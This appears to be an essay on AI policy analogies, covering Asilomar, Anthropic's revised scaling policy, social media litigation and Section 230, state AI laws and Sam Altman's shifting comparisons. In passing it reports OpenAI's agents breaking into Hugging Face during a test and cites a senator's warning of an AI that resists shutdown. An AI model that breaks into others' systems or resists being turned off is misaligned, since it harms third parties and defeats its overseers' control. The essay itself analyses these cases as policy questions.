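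Anthropic (2026) gives two more reasons in its announcement of the new policy. The first is that one company may be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that nobody can yet protect model weights from the most capable states. The second is that the thresholds turned out to be much less clear than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Slower laboratory trials finish after more powerful models have come out.

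The NIH relaxed its rules because years of experiments had shown that the organisms were mostly harmless. Anthropic can also describe its rules as changing with experience, but it had not learned that the danger was smaller. It relaxed its promise while admitting that it was less able than before to show that its models were safe.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. The second conclusion goes too far, because the old policy led Anthropic to build filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic switched the filters on in May 2025 and says it met its own standard for them at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first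 version, and California and New York later passed laws requiring developers to publish such plans.

So the voluntary policy worked while it required little sacrifice. The company acknowledges that it had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind when it changed the policy, but it thought the choice likely enough to remove the promise in advance. A promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing puts it at a disadvantage. If one of the most safety-minded developers doesn't expect to keep such a promise alone, it would be unwise to rely on the others to do so.

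### Who decides what counts as a risk

The criticism so far is that AI companies can't copy Asilomar, but a deeper one is that they shouldn't want to. In *Taking responsibility*, published in *Science*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is not any particular rule but an approach to self-regulation, in which scientists take responsibility for governing themselves. This is supposed to win public trust and secure the benefits of the technology. He thinks it can keep the public quiet and scientists independent for a while, but has produced distrust in the long run.

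The limits of the approach were visible from the first session in 1975, when David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of biological weapons and of the genetic engineering of people. He and Berg later said that the conference succeeded because it kept to questions that scientists could answer. That is partly right, since the participants could hardly have settled the ethics of altering human beings in four days. But the scientists also decided which questions the conference would consider. According to Cobb, the Soviet Union had recently begun a huge secret weapons programme, and members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

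Blue and Hogan apply this criticism to AI. They argue that FLI's meeting restricted public involvement, strengthened the industry's control over regulation, and promoted longtermism, which gives great weight to protecting people who will live in the distant future. They point out that the principles don't explain what counts as a benefit, or for whom, and assume that AI will eventually become superintelligent. People who might prefer not to build superintelligence at all had little chance to say so, and the invited attendees, many of them AI developers, were unlikely to reach that conclusion themselves.

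Other parts of their case are weaker. They say that many sessions were about ways to avoid regulation, but the session on law that they quote was about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep up with AI. The pause letter also called on governments to step in, which fits badly with the charge that FLI simply wanted the industry to regulate itself.

Cambridge offers some evidence against the reply, which the defenders might make, that the public would have been too slow or too frightened to make good rules in 1975. After months of hearings, the city's review board let the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards. People with no training in biology reached roughly the same conclusion as the experts, and the city's residents had a reason to accept it. Cambridge is only one city, and its board could build on the NIH's work, but this suggests that public involvement need not lead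 to panic or a permanent ban.

Some of the original organisers came to share the critics' doubts. Blue and Hogan describe a meeting in 2000 that brought many of them back to Asilomar with philosophers, lawyers and officials. The participants agreed that the original model no longer suited biotechnology because opinion had become too polarised and commercial interests too strong. Both objections apply at least as well to AI, yet FLI chose the same site and much of the same format in 2017.

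### The 2025 meeting

The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025 tried to answer this criticism by inviting about 300 people from 25 countries, including social scientists, artists, activists and members of Indigenous groups. But GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns on genetic engineering, published a statement in which 49 organisations and 41 individuals challenged the meeting's right to draw conclusions on the public's behalf.

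AI was one of five themes, but participants discussed its use in biology rather than superintelligence or the race between companies. They worried that AI could help people design not only drugs but also dangerous molecules or organisms. Biosafety Now's *Spineless again* reports that no consensus emerged on AI. Participants wrote 27 "entreaties", or earnest requests, rather than trying to produce a single statement, and the organisers published each one that at least 10% of attendees endorsed.

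Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes several practical proposals in the entreaty on AI. Companies that make DNA to order would screen for dangerous sequences, including new ones designed by AI, and keep confidential records of orders. Developers would sort biological AI models by risk into "data access levels", modeled on biosafety levels. According to the abstract of *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, many of the possible safeguards in this area don't exist yet or haven't been adequately tested.

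Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts these requests with the statement of 1975. The earlier scientists made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into a binding rule. On this view, people who endorse a request promise nothing, so regulators have nothing to adopt. That is too pessimistic, because a regulator can turn a good proposal into a rule even if the people who wrote it haven't promised to follow it. But the NIH knew in 1976 that most of the field would accept its guidelines, and a regulator can infer very little about a field's acceptance from the support of a tenth of the people at a meeting.

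One of the working groups discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA from across the living world. Its developers had left out the sequences of viruses that infect people, but within a month of its publication, a user had put that kind of data back and posted the altered model on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Data access levels would therefore need to apply to the people who download a model as well as the laboratory that trains it.

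## Social media as the warning against regulating AI too late

The biologists at Asilomar wrote their rules before genetic engineering had hurt anyone, but American politicians who want laws on AI usually cite social media, for which they think nobody wrote rules in time. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, said that Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had an obligation to do better on AI before the risks became real, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

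At the same hearing, Republican Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, and Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred the printing press comparison. Blumenthal's comparison has an advantage over both because nearly every voter has used social media. Voters can also accept it without believing that AI might kill everyone, and it appeals to both parties. Smith (2026), in *Politicians couldn’t keep kids off social media. They’ll try again with AI*, describes Republican and Democratic leaders trying to deal with AI before it becomes as common as short videos.

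Blumenthal's statement combines four claims, and a person could believe some of them without the others:

- There was a moment when Congress could have acted on social media.
- Acting then would have prevented much of the harm.
- Congress and the platforms are to blame for what happened instead.
- AI is now at the same point.

Blumenthal didn't say when the moment was. The one past mistake he named was Section 230, a law on the liability of online services that Congress passed in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed. If that was the mistake, Congress acted early, not too late, and in Blumenthal's view passed the wrong law. Any legislature that hurries to regulate AI runs the same risk. Senator Dick Durbin seems to have had a later moment in mind, since he told the hearing that the abuse of children on social media had needed attention for almost two decades.

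Congress also acted early to protect children's privacy, with a 1998 law that requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Many platforms responded by setting a minimum age of 13, and many children lied about their age. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico judge was still ordering Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to try to build a better way of spotting users under 13. A stricter law with better enforcement might have worked, so the second claim may still be true, but an early law is not enough by itself.

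### Section 230

Under Section 230, an online service is generally not liable for what its users post. If somebody posts a damaging lie about a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the person who wrote it but not the site. The law also protects sites that remove posts in good faith. Congress added this protection soon after a 1995 New York ruling made it riskier for a service to moderate posts than to moderate nothing. The court had let an investment firm sue Prodigy, an early online service, over a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards.

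The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing in March 2026 to mark the law's thirtieth anniversary. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, has argued that the law let technology companies "escape accountability" and warned Congress not to repeat the mistake with AI, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). Senator Brian Schatz said that the companies know about the harassment, fraud and harm to children on their platforms, but that stopping it would cost them money and the law gives them no reason to do so.

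Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar who used to work for Google, defended Section 230 as the least bad option. She argued that repealing it would not force platforms to remove most of the speech people complain about, including a great deal of hate speech and misinformation, because the Constitution protects that speech. Platforms that faced lawsuits over users' posts would either delete anything risky or give up moderating, and only the largest companies could afford the legal bills. Her example was Veoh, a YouTube competitor that won its court case but went bankrupt in the process.

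If she is right, Congress could not have ordered platforms to take down lawful posts at any point, but it could have passed a federal privacy law, made it easier for people to move their data and contacts to another platform, or protected researchers who study the platforms from lawsuits. Keller and another witness, Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommended measures of this kind in 2026, and none of them depends on recent technology. So there is a decent case that Congress missed an opportunity, though a smaller one than Blumenthal implied.

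The hearing also showed how long an early law can last. Congress last changed Section 230 in 2018, and the senators mostly agreed that it needed reform but not on how to reform it.

In 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230. Blumenthal described it at a second hearing that July, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The bill may be unnecessary, because a chatbot's maker can't easily argue that somebody else wrote the chatbot's answers, and Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. If courts agree, AI companies have been open to lawsuits from the start, which social media companies mostly were not.

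### The verdicts of 2026

Section 230 protects platforms from claims about other people's posts, so lawyers for injured users began suing over the platforms' design instead. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman whom the court called Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and endless feeds. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury found in March that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

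A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found in a case brought by the state that Meta hid the full scope of the harm its apps did to mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. In August a judge ruled on the second part of the case and called Meta's conduct a public nuisance. The judge concluded that Meta's design features had contributed to higher rates of depression, self-harm, eating disorders and suicide risk among young people, and that its platforms had contributed to the sexual exploitation of children, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026).

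| When | Who decided | Outcome | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | New Mexico jury | Meta broke the state's law on unfair practices 75,000 times | $375 million |
| March | Los Angeles jury | Meta and YouTube designed their apps negligently and failed to warn users | $6 million, half of it punitive |
| August | New Mexico judge | Meta created a public nuisance and must pay for treatment and prevention | $567 million |
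| August | Settlement with 52 attorneys general | Meta admits no wrongdoing and limits teenagers' use of its apps | Up to $17.1 billion |
| October | New Mexico judge, after a jury verdict in a separate case | Meta misled Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech | $25 billion |

Until late August, the sums were trivial for Meta. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) notes that investors seemed unconcerned by the $942 million in New Mexico judgments, and that the company made about $60 billion in 2025. At that rate, it earned $942 million in less than six days. The $17.1 billion settlement is more serious because it amounts to over three months' profit. Meta agreed to it less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). It covers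 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), and restricts how long and how late teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram.

*'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that jurors in the October case had counted 43,899,720 violations, each with a penalty of up to $5,000. The total came to about $219 billion before the judge reduced it. Meta also kept settling with individuals. CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* reports two such settlements that month, in a case where Snap remained a defendant.

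Politicians quickly used the March verdicts to argue for new laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, held a hearing in May on why the verdicts required federal action. In *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), from Blackburn's office, Blumenthal said that the two juries had legally recognised that "social media companies are hurting children". His claim goes further than the verdicts. The Los Angeles jury decided what had harmed one woman, and the New Mexico jury decided that one company had broken a consumer law. Of that year's decisions, only the New Mexico judge's nuisance ruling made a general finding about young people's mental health, and Meta said it would appeal.

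The legal theory behind the cases is also less secure than the headlines suggest. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) warns in its headline that people who welcomed the verdicts should understand what they were cheering for, even though the site calls Meta a terrible company. Design and content are hard to separate, because an endless feed does little harm if there is nothing harmful or compelling in it. The defendants in Los Angeles repeatedly objected that questions were straying into content. In New Mexico, the judge declined to make Meta change its algorithms because he thought this could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. Higher courts may take the same view of other parts of these cases.

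### How much harm social media did

Meta responded to the verdicts by saying that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but researchers with no such interest also disagree about the evidence.

Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, has argued since 2017 that smartphones and social media explain much of the rise in depression among American teenagers that began in the early 2010s. The timing fits, but many other things changed in those years, and unhappy teenagers may go online more, which would produce a correlation even if social media had no effect on them.

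In a 2019 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that existing research did not show that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the whole population.

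Stronger evidence of harm comes from Facebook's early spread from one American college to the next. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened a measure of mental health by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. Students didn't choose when it arrived, so a tendency for unhappy students to use Facebook more can't easily explain the result. But the effect is modest, and the study covers college students using the Facebook of the mid-2000s, before autoplay videos and algorithmic feeds aimed at 13-year-olds.

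These findings are compatible with the Los Angeles verdict, because a product with a small average effect can still seriously harm some people, and a small effect on tens of millions of teenagers is a large effect in total. The findings are harder to reconcile with the view that Congress could have prevented most of a national mental health crisis by regulating social media.

Some of the blame doesn't depend on this dispute. The New Mexico lawsuit followed an investigation in which officials set up a profile for a fictional 13-year-old girl. The state's attorney general said the profile quickly filled with sexual content and messages from predators, and people can object to that whatever social media's effect on average well-being. It is also wrong for a company to mislead its users, however much harm results.

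Researchers have had about twenty years to study social media and still haven't settled how much it harms teenagers. Legislators who wait for conclusive evidence about AI chatbots will probably wait a long time too, and those who act now will have even less evidence than they have about Instagram. This uncertainty favours rules that produce evidence, such as audits and access for researchers, because they are useful whether the harm turns out to be large or small.

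### The remedies

People who make the comparison usually call for some combination of early rules, liability, outside audits, protection for children, and freedom for states to pass their own laws. In May 2023 Blumenthal asked for the first three, wanting companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access, and pay for the harm they cause. By July he was also calling for a new regulatory agency and licences for high-risk AI development. Licensing has little to do with the comparison, since hardly anyone had proposed it as a fix for social media's problems.

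Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said at a hearing on children's screen time early in 2026 that Congress had failed to act on social media for a decade. She said it could not tell states to "stand down from protecting their kids" in the meantime, according to the committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*.

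Luca Belli, who co-founded the Twitter team that studied the ethics of the company's algorithms, makes the fullest argument for audits. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026), he recalls that platforms began giving outside researchers internal data in the late 2010s. No American law required this, so the companies could stop. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In 2023, Twitter ended free access for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to see what was spreading on its platforms.

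Belli thinks AI is now in the same position. The European Union's AI Act and California's main law on frontier AI both rely mostly on companies to test themselves. Each company chooses the method, defines the harmful behaviour and publishes the result. He prefers the way Europe regulates food, where the law defines "safe" and public authorities take their own samples.

The comparison with social media is most useful on researchers' access, because the cause of the problem is the same. A company that can withdraw access whenever it likes will be tempted to do so when the findings are embarrassing, whether it runs a feed or a chatbot. The food example is less convincing because officials can test milk for bacteria by methods that everyone accepts, while no comparable test shows that a chatbot won't encourage a lonely teenager to hurt himself.

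### Feeds, chatbots and companions

A social media feed mostly selects from what other people have posted, whereas a chatbot composes a reply that only the user and the company can see. Belli points out that this makes chatbots harder to audit, because researchers can collect public posts from outside but need users to donate their conversations. Privacy also matters more with chatbots, because people tell them directly about their illnesses and secrets, while a social media company might guess from someone's clicks that he owns a dog. OpenAI already shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users, and Belli asks what a chatbot will advertise to someone who has just told it something he has never told another person.

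His third lesson is about incentives. Social media companies tuned their recommendation systems to hold people's attention, and these systems supposedly led users down "rabbit holes" of ever more extreme material. A chatbot company that sells subscriptions has less reason to keep people talking than one that sells advertisements, so the social media comparison fits better as AI companies take up advertising.

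The social media analogy fits companion apps best. These chatbots play a friend or romantic partner, and their makers profit when users become attached to them. Twenge told the screen-time hearing that she worried about companion apps even more than about social media, and Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, said they exploit children's need to attach to other people. Twenge acknowledged that AI is so new that there is much less research on it. The experts may be right, but for now they are extrapolating from what they know about child development.

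Chatbots should be easier to quit than social media in one respect. A teenager who leaves Instagram may lose touch with friends who stay, but people don't use chatbots to keep in touch with friends. However, a regulator can negotiate a settlement with Meta, and that option doesn't exist for a model that a teenager has downloaded and runs on his own computer.

### What the comparison misses

In a July 2023 speech, Blumenthal warned of engineered viruses, an AI that resists being turned off, and human extinction, and then said that Congress could not repeat its mistakes on social media. These dangers go far beyond anything social media has done. The comparison gives Congress a reason to act quickly, but it doesn't help decide what to do about an AI that resists being turned off.

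Social media's harms built up slowly among its users, and many of the victims could eventually sue. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, harmed another company when they broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Age limits, warning labels and rules about addictive design would not have prevented the break-in. An audit of products on the market would have come too late, because the danger arose inside the developer's research programme. Of the remedies used for social media, only liability applies fairly well to such a case, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows.

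Even liability works badly for the worst cases. New Mexico sued Meta over children's safety in December 2023 and won the second part of the case in August 2026, when Meta was still able to pay. A cyberattack on a power grid or an engineered pandemic could do more damage than any AI company can pay for. The threat of lawsuits discourages ordinary carelessness, but it gives a company little extra reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay, because it can't lose more than it would in bankruptcy.

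Keller's constitutional objection is also much weaker here. Congress can't tell a platform to remove lawful opinions, but no one has a free-speech right to break into another company's computers. Legislators who concluded from social media that regulation always conflicts with the First Amendment may be too timid about regulating AI agents.

National security hardly featured in the early debates about social media, but it has already shaped AI policy. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. The government thus intervened early, before or soon after release, but without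 a law designed for the purpose.

### The 1990s as a success

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, gives nearly the opposite account of the same law. He said at the March hearing that lawsuits over other people's speech had threatened to ruin the first internet companies, so Washington chose a "light-touch regulatory approach" in 1996 to preserve a competitive free market. Supporters of light regulation credit this choice with the success of American internet companies and want Congress to take the same approach to AI.

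Section 230 surely helped companies whose whole business was other people's posts, but it is much less clear that light regulation explains American dominance. In 2000, the European Union also gave websites a conditional shield from liability for users' content, and its strict privacy law took effect only in 2018, yet Europe produced no equivalent of Google or Facebook. China censored its internet heavily throughout and still produced several giants, including the company behind TikTok. The United States also had more venture capital, a huge market with one main language, and a network developed with government money.

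Cruz undermined part of the story himself when he complained, in the same speech, that the large platforms had become the new gatekeepers of speech, as newspapers and television networks once were. If he is right, light regulation made some companies very successful but did not preserve the competition he says it was meant to protect.

Blumenthal and Cruz could both be right about the past. Section 230 may have helped American companies grow and also left them with little reason to protect children. If so, people can't use that history to choose between the two policies, just as they couldn't use Munich and Versailles to decide what to do about Iran. They have to judge how much harm to accept for economic growth, and whether AI involves the same tradeoff.

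### The fight over state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Cruz led the effort in the Senate and argued that the country should treat AI as it had treated the early internet. The moratorium was part of a large budget bill, and according to Cantwell, one version would have denied states money from a $42 billion broadband programme unless they gave up their AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

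Ten years is a long time in this industry. Ten years before that vote, OpenAI did not exist.

Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress put no federal safety rules in their place when it passed the law in 1996. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws would likewise have restricted the states without setting a national standard, a similarity that both sides usually understate. If Section 230 was a mistake, the moratorium was the closest thing to repeating it that Congress has considered.

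President Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces his administration's attempts to pre-empt state laws, or override them with federal ones. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state's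 law.

No court had ruled on that question by late November, but the pressure may still have had an effect. In May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on giving people notice. The privacy group says the change removed many important safety and testing requirements.

A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is a more serious attempt at compromise. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), specifically laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The later version,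 the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate the companies and people who use AI. This would meet much of Cantwell's concern about children, but the bill would restrict states on audits, the remedy that the social media comparison supports most.

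### The laws that have passed

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Its clearest response to a harm that AI makes worse is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which Cruz sponsored with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The act bans the publication of intimate images without the subject's consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Cruz cites it as proof that Congress can protect people online without amending Section 230.

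Blackburn and Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act would go further and make platforms take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children. The Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House did not take it up. In May 2026 Cruz promised to advance the bill and help get it signed into law by the end of the year. OpenAI endorsed it the same month, which required little sacrifice because the bill grew out of complaints about social media companies.

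States have done more:

- The California and New York laws on publishing safety plans, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, apply to the largest frontier developers and also make them report critical incidents to state officials.
- Illinois has passed a law that will make frontier developers hire independent auditors.
- California will soon begin to approve and oversee independent organisations that check AI risks.
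- A separate California law of 2025 covers companion chatbots. Their operators must have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

States began to regulate frontier models within three years of ChatGPT's release, which is early compared with social media. Ramzanali and Lenhart still think laws on a few frontier companies will be incomplete, because AI developers train models on data from the web and social media and reach customers through search engines and app stores, and Congress never properly regulated those markets. They want a new federal agency with powers over safety testing, competition and data. The heads of several AI companies prefer an industry body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers, but Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that the stockbrokers' body enforces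 federal laws and answers to a government regulator, and AI has no equivalent laws or regulator.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of the House from January, and Trahan has called for rewriting the FRONTIER Act around "floor preemption". Federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. If it gave a company 15 days to report an incident, for example, a state could still require a report within three. Other cases would be harder, because a court might have to decide whether a state law that requires audits but little disclosure protects people more than a federal law that requires disclosure but little auditing. Trump could also veto the bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to push the new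 Congress back towards light regulation.

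## Whether the analogies shaped decisions or justified them

Members of Congress began promising in 2023 not to repeat with AI the mistakes they had made with social media, but by December 2026 Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI. The comparison may have been only rhetoric, or its supporters may have meant it and lost. The four tests of whether an analogy was used as justification (private use, fit with the policy, unwelcome implications and constancy) can help distinguish these explanations.

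Private use of the analogies is the hardest to establish for AI. Khong could study what American officials said to one another in 1965, but most of the evidence about AI policy is speeches, testimony and press releases written to persuade, with one good exception that came out of a lawsuit.

### Altman's email to Musk

Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces an email that Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should "start a Manhattan Project for AI". He expected many of the top 50 or so researchers to join, and suggested that a non-profit could hold the technology for the world while the staff earned something like start-up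 pay.

The email is public because Musk later sued Altman. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. Tech Emails, an online archive, files the message under that case.

Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December, so Altman was using the analogy in private about seven months before the decision. No other case here has evidence this good. But he was also trying to interest a rich man in a project, much as Eden was trying to win over Eisenhower. He had also given his reasons, which were roughly Szilard's in 1939, before he mentioned the Manhattan Project. He may have learned the argument from the history of the bomb, or used that history to describe an argument he already had.

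Altman's plan resembled the Manhattan Project in some respects, since he wanted to gather the best scientists and beat a rival. According to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*, he later proposed a small elite team with five leaders, including himself and Musk, and Musk agreed. The senders of another email to Musk, in the Tech Emails archive, said they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind, "could create an AGI dictatorship". So the fear of a rival was not just a public justification.

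In other respects the plan was nearly the opposite of the Manhattan Project. Altman wanted the technology to belong to the world rather than be kept secret by an army, and he later asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took a share of American GDP that would have been about $75 billion in 2016, more than 3,000 times the yearly amount Altman requested.

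The analogy probably helped shape the idea of one concentrated team racing a rival, but had little influence on ownership, secrecy or scale. The evidence for this is moderate, and would be stronger if Altman had written a note to himself, as Johnson did.

### Altman's two testimonies

In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could "take that license away", and OpenAI proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA the same month. Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, compares this with Altman's testimony of 8 May 2025 to a committee chaired by Ted Cruz. When Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI", Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous."

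Some accounts overstate the change. In a summary of the hearing, Lima-Strong wrote that Altman rejected proposals that developers vet their systems before release. The official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*, shows that the question was about government approval. Altman did not say that companies should release models untested. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no, and that "some policy is good".

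He may also have meant something narrower than his critics assume. In 2023 OpenAI did not want licences required for models well below a high threshold, whereas Cruz asked about AI in general and worded the question so that approval sounded bad. A person can favour licences for a few extreme systems and oppose them for everything else without contradiction. But Altman didn't make that distinction in his answer, though he could easily have done so.

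Or Altman may have changed his mind. He told Schatz that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid of policy going too far. One of his examples was Europe, where OpenAI launches some products late because of a long process before release. These delays hurt users, but they have little to do with the dangers for which he had proposed licences. Mowshowitz instead guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed political mood.

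Altman's analogies changed along with his advice. In 2025 he called himself "a child of the internet revolution" and told the senators that what happened with the internet should happen again. Nine months later in New Delhi, he returned to the nuclear comparison and said the world might need "something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In April he compared OpenAI's latest policy ideas to President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that critics called those ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

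| Date | Audience | Comparison | What he wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | US Senate and OpenAI's readers | Nuclear oversight | Licences for powerful models, and inspectors for superintelligence projects |
| May 2025 | US Senate | The early internet | "Sensible regulation that does not slow us down" |
| February 2026 | International summit in New Delhi | Nuclear oversight | A body to coordinate regulation between countries |
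| April 2026 | Readers of Axios | The New Deal | A set of policies for an economy with superintelligence |

Altman has been fairly consistent about international bodies. In July 2026 he again proposed one, this time a forum led by the United States, in the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as saying that the forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". This arrangement is close to the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

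Altman's position on domestic law has moved much more than his position on an international agency. Supporting an international agency places little burden on OpenAI while no government is close to creating one, but Cruz's committee could have written a bill. The nuclear analogy therefore fails the test of constancy on domestic law, which was the remedy most likely to bind the company. This is moderately strong evidence that the analogy did not determine Altman's view of American regulation, but it does not show that he was insincere in 2023.

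OpenAI's position changed again in September 2026. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He wrote that a recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to support some state bills it had not endorsed before. That is a respectable reason, though the company also had a reputation to repair after its agents broke into Hugging Face. He lists California's SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported, but the Fortune article on the New Deal comparison reports that a critic named Calvin accused the company of using intimidation to undermine that bill while legislators were debating it.

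Lehane made no nuclear comparison. OpenAI's chief executive had used the nuclear analogy earlier but opposed prior approval in 2025, and the company asked for strict rules in 2026 without using the analogy. Something other than the analogy seems to decide what OpenAI wants from Congress.

### The race with China

One of Cruz's own two comparisons is the race with China. When he announced the 2025 hearing, which had *Winning the AI Race* in its title, he said that America should "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this as an example of how talk of an arms race limits regulation at home and reduces international agreements to statements of principle. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the researcher Samm Sacks as saying it is an "open secret" in Washington that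 people can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. The article accepts that some who promote the idea of a race believe in it, while others want contracts, looser rules or returns on their investments.

The nuclear arms race is a poor precedent for Cruz's remedy. The United States raced the Soviet Union while keeping nuclear weapons in government hands, classifying the research and licensing civilian reactors. Anyone who took that race as a guide would expect tighter control of AI companies. At the same hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the winner would be the country whose technology was most widely adopted abroad. He wanted the government to drop limits on how many advanced chips some 120 countries could buy, though he supported controls to keep the chips from reaching China. No country tried to win the nuclear arms race by selling its weapons widely. Smith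 was describing competition for market share. That may be the right way to think about AI, but if so, the stakes are not those of an arms race.

When people use the arms race analogy to argue against regulation, it mostly justifies decisions rather than shaping them. The evidence for this is moderate because it rests on the analogy's poor fit and on public statements.

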